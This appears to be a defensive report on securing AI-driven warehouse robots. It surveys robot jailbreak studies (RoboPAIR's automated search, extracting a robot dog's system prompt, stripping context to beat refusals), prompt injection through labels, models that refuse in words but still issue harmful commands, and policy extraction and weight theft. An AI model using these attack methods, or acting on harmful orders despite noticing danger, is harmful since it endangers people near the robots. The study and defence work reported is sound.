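Safeguards reduce a model's usefulness mainly through false alarms. With the Opus 4.6 release, Anthropic introduced new safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production and caused less delay. In its browser test of that model, attackers succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the new safeguards and one (0.26%) with the old ones. This difference is too small to show that the new safeguards are weaker. Even if they were slightly weaker, the reduction in false alarms could still make the change worthwhile, though a 15-fold reduction may leave too many.

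Filters can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a classifier for cybersecurity risks that passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's benchmark, this happened in about half of the coding runs, so users would often have got a less capable model than the one they chose. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only through those requests, not through any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may slightly overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, because the requests passed to Opus 4.8 were not a random sample and may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The successful attacks matter to customers either way, because the system they are buying includes the older model.

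### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Training and filtering both depend on a model recognising an attack. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that isolate untrusted content from the part of the system that decides what to do next. Such a design limits what an injection can change even if the model fails to recognise it.

The warehouse could divide the work between two models. The first receives only the supervisor's request and writes a plan, such as "read the order number on each box, look up its dock in the stock system, and take it there". The second reads the label, but it has no tools and can return only an order number. An ordinary program checks that the answer has the right format and that the order exists, then carries out the next step of the plan.

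In symbols, the first model turns the request u into a plan P, and the second turns the outside text x into a value v from a permitted set V. The action is then

a = P(v), with v in V.

An attacker who controls the label text x can influence the extracted value v but not the plan P. If the set of allowed values V contains 500 current orders and the stock system assigns them to 12 docks, a false label can only send a box to one of those docks. It can't make the robot leave the building or email the customer list, because the plan has no step for either. The attacker can't add one, because the model that writes the plan never reads the label and the model that reads the label can't call tools.

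A false label can still send the box to the wrong one of those docks, because the design does not check that the value is true. A weight or barcode check would help. The protection also disappears if the program passes the label's full text back to the first model, which is a tempting shortcut when a job goes wrong.

The main drawback of this defence is reduced flexibility. The first model has to plan for events it has not seen, so it can't respond freely to an unexpected email or a blocked aisle. The defence is poorly suited to requests like "deal with whatever this customer asks for", where the outside text is supposed to determine the task. The company also has to define the permitted values, write the checks and have a person handle the exceptions. These drawbacks are modest for moving boxes between known docks, but they would remove much of the reason to have a general office assistant.

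Safety signs can fit into the same design if the warehouse limits them to a short list of effects, such as slowing down, stopping, taking another approved route or calling a person. The model that reads signs picks one of these and cannot set a new destination. A wet-floor sign then works as it should, and the note about the mugs can at most make the robot ask the supervisor. Anyone who can print a sign can still stop a robot, so the system should record which sign caused each stop and send someone to check the sign.

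## Preventing misuse of a learned policy

Misuse, unlike prompt injection, comes from people who already command the model or have a copy of it. A supervisor could order a robot to do harm, a competitor could copy the policy, and anyone can download open weights and retrain them. These cases need separate defences, because a model that refuses every harmful order can still be copied.

### The first jailbreaks of robots

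In 2024, two teams got language models to carry out harmful orders through robots. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presented RoboPAIR, which searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes an order, the robot's model responds, and another model scores the response for harm. A fourth model checks that the robot could run the commands, because methods designed for chatbots often produced commands the robot didn't have. The first model receives the harm score and writes a new order, for up to ten rounds.

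The team tried seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, on each of three systems, with five trials per task.

| System | Attacker's access | Direct order | Order repeated with less context | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | White-box | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A written plan |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Grey-box | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot's actions |
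| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog | Black-box | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 | Physical movement |

The automated search was hardly necessary, since leaving out some of the context worked nearly as well. The results also show how hard it is to define a successful attack. A robot that walked forward and sat down was counted as delivering a bomb because an earlier order had mentioned one. Robey and colleagues conclude that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on the situation, since walking forward is dangerous only if somebody is in the way.

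Keeping the system closed did not protect the Go2. The team got it to reveal its confidential system prompt, used that prompt to run the search on their own computers, and read the resulting orders aloud to the robot. They also found that the model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, a command that a language model should never have access to.

*BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who could only talk to the robot. The team wrote 277 harmful orders and tried three ways of getting the model to accept them. With GPT-4-turbo, direct orders produced the harmful action 25% of the time, compared with 65% to 83% for the three methods. In tests with real robot arms, the methods worked about 69% of the time, compared with 23% for direct orders. Popular chatbot jailbreaks did worse than direct orders because the model only talked instead of acting as a robot.

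### Refusing in words but not in action

A language model that controls a robot usually produces a reply for the user and a list of commands for the software. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could apologise and refuse in the reply while listing the harmful command, which the software then runs despite the refusal. They suggest that safety training concentrates on ordinary language, so it is less effective for output that looks like code.

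One check compares the model's reply with its commands. On an open model, it reduced the success rate of an attack that exploits mismatches between the two from 36% to 21%. A simpler rule would be to discard all commands that come with a refusal. Neither helps much when the model doesn't detect a harmful order, because then there is no refusal. For example, a model may reject an order that names an injury but accept one that describes only the movements that would cause it. The check reduced the success rate of that attack only from 60% to 58%.

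### Recognising danger and acting anyway

Current models are better at refusing, but the gap remains. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which completing the task always causes harm. In one, the model is told to close a microwave door while a cat is in the way. They tested twelve general models that control a robot arm through simple commands and separately asked each model whether the instruction was risky. The table shows eight of the twelve models. The remaining runs failed for other reasons.

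| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
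| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |

Gemma caused little harm only because it failed at most of the tasks. In about half of all harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16%, it noticed a danger and went ahead anyway. Fable 5.2, for example, put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. Models did worst in scenes like this, where they had to put medicine or cleaning products near food, a baby or a kitten. In these scenes, they refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm in 61.1% of runs.

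Asking a model about the risk evidently makes it consider that risk. A developer could therefore add a separate risk question before each job, but would need to know how often the question blocks safe work. Chang and colleagues' results don't show this, because they asked the question only about hazardous instructions. Having the model write out its reasoning before acting made almost no difference. A reminder that the people and animals were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4% across the twelve models.

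These results may overstate the danger in a finished product. The models used a low level of reasoning where that could be set, and their instructions didn't mention safety. The simulator also checked only for dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, not for injuries.

Still, although Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of robot jailbreaks in Google DeepMind's test, here it caused harm in 37.3% of runs where only the image revealed the hazard. It caused harm in 9.9% of runs where the original instruction stated the harm, but a malicious user can avoid stating it.

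Disguising the orders made little difference on average, though weaker models were easier to fool. When vague descriptions replaced the names of dangerous objects, the three best models still refused at least 92% of the scenes they had refused before. GPT-6 Luna still refused 36% of the scenes it had refused before, and Kimi K3 only 17%. These were short rewrites, and a search like RoboPAIR might get past more refusals.

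### Why a VLA rarely refuses

A VLA outputs only movements, so it can refuse only by staying still. If every instruction in its demonstrations leads to a movement, the model has no examples of instructions it should not follow.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight VLAs. Only the original OpenVLA ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous runs, but it also completed none of the safe tasks. Most of the others caused little harm because they were bad at the tasks. Fine-tuning π0.5 on hazard-free demonstrations made it better at the safe tasks but raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. The same could happen when a customer adapts a VLA to its own work.

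Adding refusals to the training data seems to help a lot. *HazardArena* (2026) fine-tuned π0 for a real robot arm and gave it matching safe and hazardous instructions, with 100 trials of each. Trained only on safe tasks, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. With refusal examples added, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. However, these instructions name the hazard, as Chang and colleagues point out, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that appear only in the scene. *HazardArena* also warns that a low completion rate on harmful tasks does not prove that the robot is refusing them.

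A harmful purpose is even harder for a VLA to detect. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave π0.5 five simulated kitchen tasks and added a reason to each. One reason for putting cream cheese in a bowl, for example, was to make a dog sick. The model completed 97% of tasks with a harmless reason and 95% to 97% with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT failed every task that came with a reason, even a harmless one, because the extra sentence disrupted it, so its failures on harmful tasks are not evidence that it is safer.

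Three widely used text filters caught 92% to 98% of the reasons that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. People recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. Most of the filters could have caught more than half of the implied cases only by also flagging about 10% of harmless instructions. Reading the model's internal values didn't solve the problem, because training for robot control had made signs of harmful intent harder to detect.

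Better filters would catch users who carelessly state a harmful purpose, but a user who knows about the filter can leave it out. An order to put cream cheese in a bowl then contains no evidence of bad intent. Whether the robot should obey depends on who is asking and where the bowl is, so the warehouse needs rules about both.

### What the vendors' tests cover

Alongside Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which tests the planner that sits above a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the planner must monitor its surroundings and enforce safety limits. The benchmark is closer to real work than asking a model whether a sentence sounds dangerous.

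Neither announcement gives ASIMOV-Agentic scores, but both refer readers to a separate safety report, which a buyer should read before relying on the benchmark. According to Google DeepMind's model card, ER 2 follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it is based on. This claim covers what the model writes, which may differ from what it makes a robot do.

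*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that a good result on the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark does not establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. No benchmark could establish this, because the same movement can be routine in one aisle and forbidden in another.

The warehouse should run its own tests with matched pairs of orders, one harmful and one harmless, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. *RoboJailBench* pairs orders in this way for each image, across 18 kinds of harm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) has 270 harmful orders for a care robot and 270 harmless counterparts. The tests should score the model's commands and the robot's movements as well as the model's replies.

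### Copying a policy from its behaviour

An attacker who can't make a robot do harm may still want to copy its model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines model extraction as copying a private model by sending it a limited number of queries. For a decision model, this is behavioural cloning with the victim's policy as the demonstrator. The attacker records what the policy observes and does, then trains another network to imitate it.

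A working robot produces a lot of suitable data. If it chooses a new chunk of movements every 0.4 seconds, an eight-hour shift gives

8 × 3,600 / 0.4 = 72,000 pairs of observations and actions.

DeepMind's on-device model can adapt from fewer than 200 examples. A competitor starting from an open vision-language-action (VLA) model could therefore plausibly copy one of a robot's jobs from a few days of recordings, if it could get both the video and the motor commands. Copying the general abilities of the robot's model would be much harder, because the recordings cover only the jobs that robot does.

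The copy would also suffer from compounding error. An attacker who can query the original policy can reduce this error with DAgger, using the policy in place of a costly human expert. Queries to the policy are therefore worth more to an attacker than the same number of recordings.

Even an imperfect copy can be useful for other attacks. The attacker has white-box access to the copy, so they can use it to compute adversarial patches, then try those patches on the real robot. Wang and Luan cite earlier work that used extracted models in this way.

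Most of the evidence on extraction comes from models other than robot policies. Wang and Luan review attacks on image, language, audio and graph models. The argument that robot policies can be extracted is based mainly on how cloning works. Robey and colleagues extracted the instructions given to the model in a commercial robot, the Go2, but not the model itself.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing the weights gives the attacker an exact copy of the model with no further training. Google DeepMind supplies ER 2 only over the internet, so a thief who breaks into the warehouse won't find its weights there. But Parada presents On-Device 2 as a model for robots that have to work without a connection, so its weights must be on the robot.

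They don't take up much space. A model the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, needs

3.3 billion × 2 bytes = 6.6 gigabytes,

which fits on a cheap memory stick. The warehouse has ten robots with a copy on each, and a thief needs only one. The thief might be a night-shift technician, or somebody who buys a scrapped robot with its storage still inside.

Encrypting a robot's storage protects the policy's weights while the robot is switched off, as long as the key is not stored beside them. Encryption protects the weights less while the robot is running, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them. Specialised hardware can make the weights harder to read out, but an attacker who has the robot in a workshop has plenty of time to try.

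### Finding out what was in the training data

An attacker who already has a recording can also try to work out whether the developer used it to train the model, which is called membership inference. Models often fit their training examples better than similar examples outside the training set, so the attacker can compute the behavioural-cloning loss over the recording and guess that it was used if the loss is unusually low. For example, if the model gives each recorded action a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each action in similar recordings outside the training set a probability of 0.3, their loss is 1.20. A flow-matching model does not output these probabilities, so the attacker would have to use its prediction error instead.

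Testing whether a recording was in the training data could reveal that a person had let a company film their home, or that a factory had supplied recordings to a vendor. But a guess about one recording can easily be wrong. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 homes, ten of which were in the training data. If the test detects six of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags about 56 homes, only six of them correctly. Average accuracy does not show this problem, so a developer measuring the privacy risk should look at how many training recordings an attacker can identify with very few false alarms.

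There is also less evidence here about robots. Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews of robot security focused more on attacks and defences than on privacy. Wang and Luan cite studies of other models in which poisoning the training data made membership inference more effective, which suggests that the risks can combine. Membership inference could also be used legitimately by a customer looking for signs that a vendor had trained on the customer's recordings without permission. The customer would need to allow for the same errors before accusing the vendor.

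### Whether developers should release the weights

Open weights have practical advantages for a buyer. Its engineers can run backdoor detectors that read a model's internal values, and outside researchers can check the vendor's claims. The buyer can retrain the model to fix a fault without waiting for the vendor. It can also keep using a version that works, even if the vendor withdraws it or goes out of business.

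The case for restricting access to a model's weights is that the developer loses control of the model once it releases them. Anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous flaw. Attackers also get white-box access to every robot that uses the model. A vendor that provides a model over the internet can watch for suspicious use, close an account and correct the model for all its customers.

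The safeguards matter more for some models than for others. A language-model planner has been trained to refuse some orders, so removing that training makes it more dangerous. Most of the VLAs in these tests have little refusal behaviour to remove. If developers start to add refusal examples to the training data, as *HazardArena* did, the argument for restriction will become stronger, because further fine-tuning could presumably undo the refusal behaviour.

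Closed models have not been consistently safer than open ones in current tests. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the models that refused most were closed, but GPT-6 Luna, also closed, caused nearly as much harm as Kimi K3. RoboPAIR succeeded in every trial against both the open driving model and the closed robot dog. A robot's owner can also make it do harm with a conventional program, so an open VLA adds danger mainly by reducing the skill required.

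For today's VLAs, the case for open weights seems stronger than the case against, especially for a buyer that can do its own testing. The case for them is weaker for a capable planner, and it could weaken for VLAs too as they learn to do more without special training. A buyer with no engineers of its own gets few of the benefits of open weights but is still more exposed to adversarial patches.

### Checks on people, places and copies

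The warehouse can't rely on its models to recognise every harmful order, so it should limit who can give orders. If a robot obeys any voice within range, a visitor can command it as easily as a supervisor can. Each order should therefore come from a named person who has logged in, or from a program with its own credentials.

Each person should be able to order only what their job requires, and each area should have its own limits. If R is the set of actions allowed for a person and P is the set allowed in a place, the robot may carry out an action only if it belongs to both:

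allowed actions = R ∩ P.

Software outside the model has to enforce limits at run time on what each user can make a robot do. For instance, a supervisor might be allowed to send a robot to any dock, but no one could make it park in front of a fire exit, however they worded the order. A technician might be allowed to turn off obstacle avoidance, but only in the repair area and with a physical key.

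Requiring a login doesn't stop an authorised supervisor who wants to do harm. The warehouse can require a second person's approval for rare orders that could do serious damage, but doing this for every pallet would be impractical.

The vendor and the warehouse should keep a list of every copy of the weights, including those on spare robots and backup drives. Robots should be wiped before resale or scrapping, and the contract should say who checks this. If a robot goes missing, the warehouse should cancel its credentials immediately so that whoever has it can't also use the cloud planner.

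Query limits help against only some attacks. RoboPAIR needs at most ten rounds, so no practical limit would stop it. The black-box patch attack described earlier used about 200,000 queries, but one robot makes that many in less than three eight-hour shifts. A daily cap low enough to stop the attack quickly could also stop the robot. A better approach is to give each robot its own limit and look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of nearly identical images.

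The logs should record who gave each order, the model's reply, the commands it issued and the robot's actions. Investigators can then find cases where the model refused an order in its reply but still issued commands to carry it out. Logs with video also contain information about staff and visitors, and could help someone copy the policy. The warehouse should restrict access to these logs and delete the video once it is no longer needed.

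## Limiting what a compromised model can do

Data checks, tests and filters all let some attacks through, so the warehouse also has to plan for wrong output from the model. The damage will depend on what the robots can physically do, which systems the model can reach, and how quickly something else stops the robots.

### Limits in the hardware

Physical limits on a robot work regardless of the model's output. A fence keeps a robot arm out of the aisle, and a small motor can't throw a heavy box. An emergency stop should work through its own circuit or a safety controller that the model can't write to. By contrast, the language model in the Unitree robot dog that Robey and colleagues tested could switch off obstacle avoidance.

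Cutting a robot's power isn't always safe. An arm may drop what it is holding, and a two-legged robot will fall over. The site's safety engineer has to decide what counts as a safe state for each machine. A wheeled robot can brake and stay put, while a humanoid may need power for another second or two to lower itself.

Speed caps are effective because a moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv². An 80-kilogram robot carries 40 joules at 1 m/s and only 10 at half that speed. Its braking distance also falls to a quarter. However, every trip takes twice as long, so most sites would want the low cap only where people are nearby. The cap should be in the motor controller, along with a limit on force, because a compromised planner could exceed a speed limit set only in its instructions.

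### Accounts and tools

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that issue's page and write in the comment box, and it should have no access to the rest of the project. The policy forbids anything it doesn't list, and the software checks every request afresh because circumstances may have changed since the last one.

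Permissions are hard to set in advance because nobody knows what an agent needs until the user has stated the task. A second model could work out the permissions at that point, but if it reads the same web pages as the agent, an attacker's text can influence its choices too. The problem is easier for the warehouse than for a general office assistant, because the warehouse's robots do perhaps a dozen kinds of job and staff can write the permissions for each beforehand.

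The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends checking whether an agent has three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's email, search the inbox and send out what it finds. Removing any one ability prevents that theft. The warehouse's planner reads parcel labels and customer records, so it should not be able to send messages outside the company. This rule addresses data theft but not physical harm, since a robot can drive into somebody without private data or an outside connection.

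The software can also grant access for one step and revoke it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers such temporary permissions promising but says they are awkward for recurring jobs, which are much of the reason to have an agent.

### Isolation

A sandbox is a closed-off environment with its own files and a short list of network addresses it can reach. An injected instruction may do far less damage in a sandbox than on a computer that holds the company's passwords.

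For the robots, isolation means that the planner can reach the motors only through the runtime guard. The guard should run on a separate computer, because an attacker who can write to the guard can switch it off. Each robot should also have its own credentials, so that an attacker who steals one robot's credentials can't command the other nine.

### Human approval

Asking a person to confirm irreversible actions is a sensible safeguard, but people get tired of it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through the requests without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. If the warehouse's robots did 1,000 jobs a day and each needed a 30-second approval, approving them all would take more than eight hours. Ten requests a day would take five minutes, and the person might read them.

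The warehouse could therefore require approval only for actions such as sending a pallet off site, deleting stock records or turning off a safety feature. The approval screen should show the actual command and the details from the stock system, because a compromised model can describe a harmful command as safe. If nobody responds, the system should not carry out the command. Approval doesn't work for controlling movement, because a person can't approve motor commands 20 times a second.

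### How a runtime guard checks a movement

A runtime guard checks each action the model proposes before the robot takes it. The guard predicts the robot's next state and tests whether that state belongs to a safe set, such as the positions and speeds from which the robot can still stop before hitting something. If it does, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the guard substitutes the closest action that passes, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes for filters on VLAs.

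Engineers usually define the safe set with a function h that measures the safety margin. The state is safe when h is zero or more. A common rule for choosing actions is the control-barrier condition, which for a guard that works in steps is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1.

At each step, the robot may use up at most a fixed share of its remaining margin. The margin can therefore shrink towards zero without going below it, and the robot slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

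Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a rack and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs

v² / (2b) = 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m

to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate. If the rack is 0.45 m away, the margin is 0.20 m. The guard checks every 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.3, so the next margin must be at least 0.14 m.

The model outputs a command to keep going at 1 m/s. That would bring the robot to 0.35 m from the rack and cut the margin to 0.10 m, so the guard rejects it. Braking gently at 0.8 m/s² would leave a margin of about 0.142 m, which passes, and the guard sends that command instead. Braking at the full 2 m/s² would keep the margin at 0.20 m, so the guard always has at least one permitted action as long as the brakes work.

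This calculation assumes that the guard reacts instantly. If the check takes 0.2 seconds, the robot travels another

1 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.2 m

before it starts to brake, and needs 0.45 m in all. The margin in the example was therefore zero from the start, and the robot should already have been braking as hard as it could. To stop within 0.25 m despite the delay, it would have to slow to about 0.68 m/s.

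The guard has to act earlier if a person is walking towards the robot. At 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that safety engineers often assume, the person covers about 1.1 m in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. The guard then has to act while the two are still almost 1.6 m apart.

### Guards for VLAs in practice

Most VLAs produce a chunk of movements at once, so a guard that corrects each movement separately can spoil the motion. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the barrier condition to the whole chunk. In a test with a real arm, the guard steered the arm around a bottle, and the arm still finished the task. The standard formula given in the paper has a slack term, which lets the filter violate the condition, with a penalty, when it finds no action that satisfies it. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's limit is hard or allows such violations.

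*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that a guard added 49.3 milliseconds per step with π0.5 as the policy, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second. Choosing the safe action took only about 11 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent finding the objects in the camera image. At 1 m/s, the whole delay adds about 5 cm to the stopping distance.

This guard uses the model's attention to identify the object the robot should touch, then treats all others as obstacles. It sharply reduced collisions with fixed obstacles, but the tests involved no attacker. A patch that shifts the model's attention might cause the guard to exempt the wrong object. For security, a guard with its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, is better.

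Predictions of what a robot will do are never exact, so some guards calculate every state the robot could reach and reject the action if any of them is unsafe. This method is called reachability analysis. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that use it to filter plans from language models.

A guard that changes an action can also put the robot in a situation absent from its demonstrations, which can set off compounding errors. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this by training on more varied demonstrations. The warehouse should run its acceptance tests with the guard on, because the guard can change the robot's success rate.

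### Two defences tested against attacks

A guard that checks only distances would let a robot carry a box safely to the wrong dock. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) adds a second check for this. Before the job starts, the system turns the operator's request into a structured list that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, any limits, and when the permission expires. The operator confirms the list and signs it digitally. A fixed program then compares every proposed action with the list, and the action must also pass a separate safety check. Text in the camera's view can describe the scene but can't change the signed destination, so a note saying that mugs go on shelf 6 would have no effect on a job signed for shelf 4.

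The program was tested with two small language models as planners, in 240 attempts to change the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 attempts and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109. This is good evidence that the check doesn't depend on how well the planner resists attacks.

There is much less evidence about how the program handles ordinary work. It accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven successes are consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 35%. Chepuri and Srivastava report no delay measurements, and their test used no robot or simulator. The program can also enforce only the conditions written in the signed list. In an early run, the list omitted the condition that the battery had to be low, so the program allowed an unwanted return to base.

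*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) tests a more flexible check against a backdoor in a language-model planner. A second language model compares the planner's command with the user's original words before the robot receives it.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AuthGuard-R* | 109 of 109 unauthorised actions rejected | 0 of 7 actions refused | Not reported |
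| Second model in *From Prompt to Physical Action* | Success rate fell from 83% to about 20% | Accuracy about the same | Total time rose from under 1 second to 8–9 seconds |

A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 8 or 9 metres before the second model finished its check. Such a check is useful before a job starts but too slow to prevent a collision. Li and colleagues report that monitors built on large vision-language models run about one check a second, so the robot could still travel up to a metre between checks. The warehouse could use the slow check on each new job, the signed list on each action and the distance guard on each movement.

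### Why meaning is harder to check than distance

A guard can measure a distance of 30 centimetres or a force of 50 newtons, but it can't measure whether a bottle of cleaning fluid is in a dangerous place, because that depends on what is beside it and who will come along next. A signed list puts part of an action's meaning into a form a program can compare, such as an order number and a destination. It doesn't protect against a harmful order signed by an authorised supervisor.

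Some researchers have tried stating safety rules in ordinary language. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), robots with one such filter still had collisions in 44% to 46% of runs on one task and 66% to 72% on another, depending on how the filter chose its replacement action. On a third task, the version that picked the closest safe action intervened 69% of the time, and the robot never succeeded. The filter performed far too poorly for use on a robot that works near people.

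In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for harmful concepts inside the model that controls a robot. They find the pattern of internal values that goes with each of many concepts, such as "knife" or "gasoline", and have a language model rate how harmful each one is. While the robot works, the software adds up the activity of the harmful concepts, weighted by their ratings. If the total passes a threshold, the software weakens the strongest ones before the model chooses an action. They report that this cut attack success by more than 70% and preserved performance on normal tasks.

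The method requires access to the model's internal values, and it rates one concept at a time, although harm often comes from a combination of concepts. For example, a warehouse that sells kitchen knives needs its robots to handle them all day, and would want the software to react only when a knife is going somewhere it shouldn't.

Agents that operate computers raise the same problem. A rule about mouse clicks is almost meaningless, because a click at the same point on the screen may cancel an order or pay for it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where "pay this invoice" looks different from "cancel". For office work, checking messages instead of clicks can recover much of an action's meaning. This method is not available for a robot pushing a bottle across a table, because the action sends no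 such message.

### Updates, rollback and fallback

A vendor's update can replace a model that the warehouse has spent weeks testing. It is safer to install the update on one robot, compare that robot with the other nine, and then extend it to the rest in stages. If each robot does 100 jobs a day and a new fault appears in one job in 1,000, running the update on one robot for ten days gives about a 63% chance of seeing the fault. Staging works better against accidental faults than against attackers, since an attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until all ten robots have the update before triggering it.

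To roll back, the warehouse needs the old weights, the file that converts action tokens into movements, and the guard's settings, all from the same version. It should also keep a list of approved versions, or an attacker could force a return to one with a known flaw. It should never roll back its records of used permissions. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that restoring an old copy could make a completed job's authorisation valid again.

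The guard can also fail. If it crashes, the motor controller must not run whatever the model sends. Chepuri and Srivastava's program refuses all ordinary actions when anything is missing or out of date, but allows a few emergency ones authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked position or calling for help.

If a robot always stops when in doubt, attackers can easily halt the warehouse, even by making the model think for too long. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed time limit, after which the robot switches to a smaller model or a simpler policy. It also found that the system can often detect from an answer's first few words that it will be slow.

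For a longer failure, the warehouse needs a conventional fallback, such as a fixed route between the shelves and two docks. The fallback will handle fewer kinds of job. It should not rely on the cloud planner, the VLA or the same camera software, because the attack that stopped the robots may then stop the fallback too.

### Present duties and guidance

Most guidance on agents is voluntary. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to keep working on defences against injection and poisoned memory. It asks the companies that deploy agents to provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. This division is reasonable, though it comes from the developers' side and leaves much of the work to their customers. The Forum also recommends existing security frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST has begun work on agents in particular, including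 a 2025 proposal to adapt its catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems.

The main international standard for the machines themselves is ISO 10218, which has one part for industrial robots and another for the systems built around them. Its 2025 revision added requirements for robots that share a space with people and for cybersecurity where it affects safety. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, so the warehouse's arms on wheeled bases may need to meet both standards. These standards are useful for stops, speeds and distances, but a buyer can't use them to determine whether a VLA has a backdoor.

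The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and moved machinery into a separate regime.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, replacing the older Machinery Directive | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
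| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI-specific requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

An agent that moves boxes in the stock system is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, while one that helps decide whom to hire probably is. Companies don't yet have a full set of technical standards for meeting the duties that apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

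Trade unions object to the change for machinery. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) say in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that AI safeguards may now be missing until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. They are right that the machinery rules don't yet have AI-specific equivalents for the AI Act's duties on data governance and quality management. But the law firm Cooley notes that the original date for AI in machinery was August 2027, so the delay is one year. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, points out that general safety requirements still apply in the meantime.

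The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also affects who is responsible after an update. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. The regulation defines this as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. The vendor's planned updates don't count, but a warehouse's retraining of a VLA on its own demonstrations could, so the warehouse should get the manufacturer's written agreement first.

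The same law treats software as a safety component if it is meant to reduce a risk, its failure would endanger people, it is sold separately, and the machine can work without it. This is another reason to leave emergency braking to a conventional guard. If the VLA only moves boxes and a simpler system protects people, both the engineering case and the legal case are easier to make.

### Reporting an incident

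When a robot does something dangerous or inexplicable, staff should stop it and save the logs, the model version and its memory contents before anyone restarts it. How many robots to stop depends on how the attack probably got in. Staff should stop all ten if they suspect an update, but usually not if they suspect a misleading label.

The warehouse should tell its suppliers the same day, because other customers may have the same flaw.

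| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shift staff | Site's safety engineer and IT security manager | Immediately, including near misses |
| Warehouse | Robot maker, VLA vendor and planner's provider | Any suspected attack or unexplained dangerous movement |
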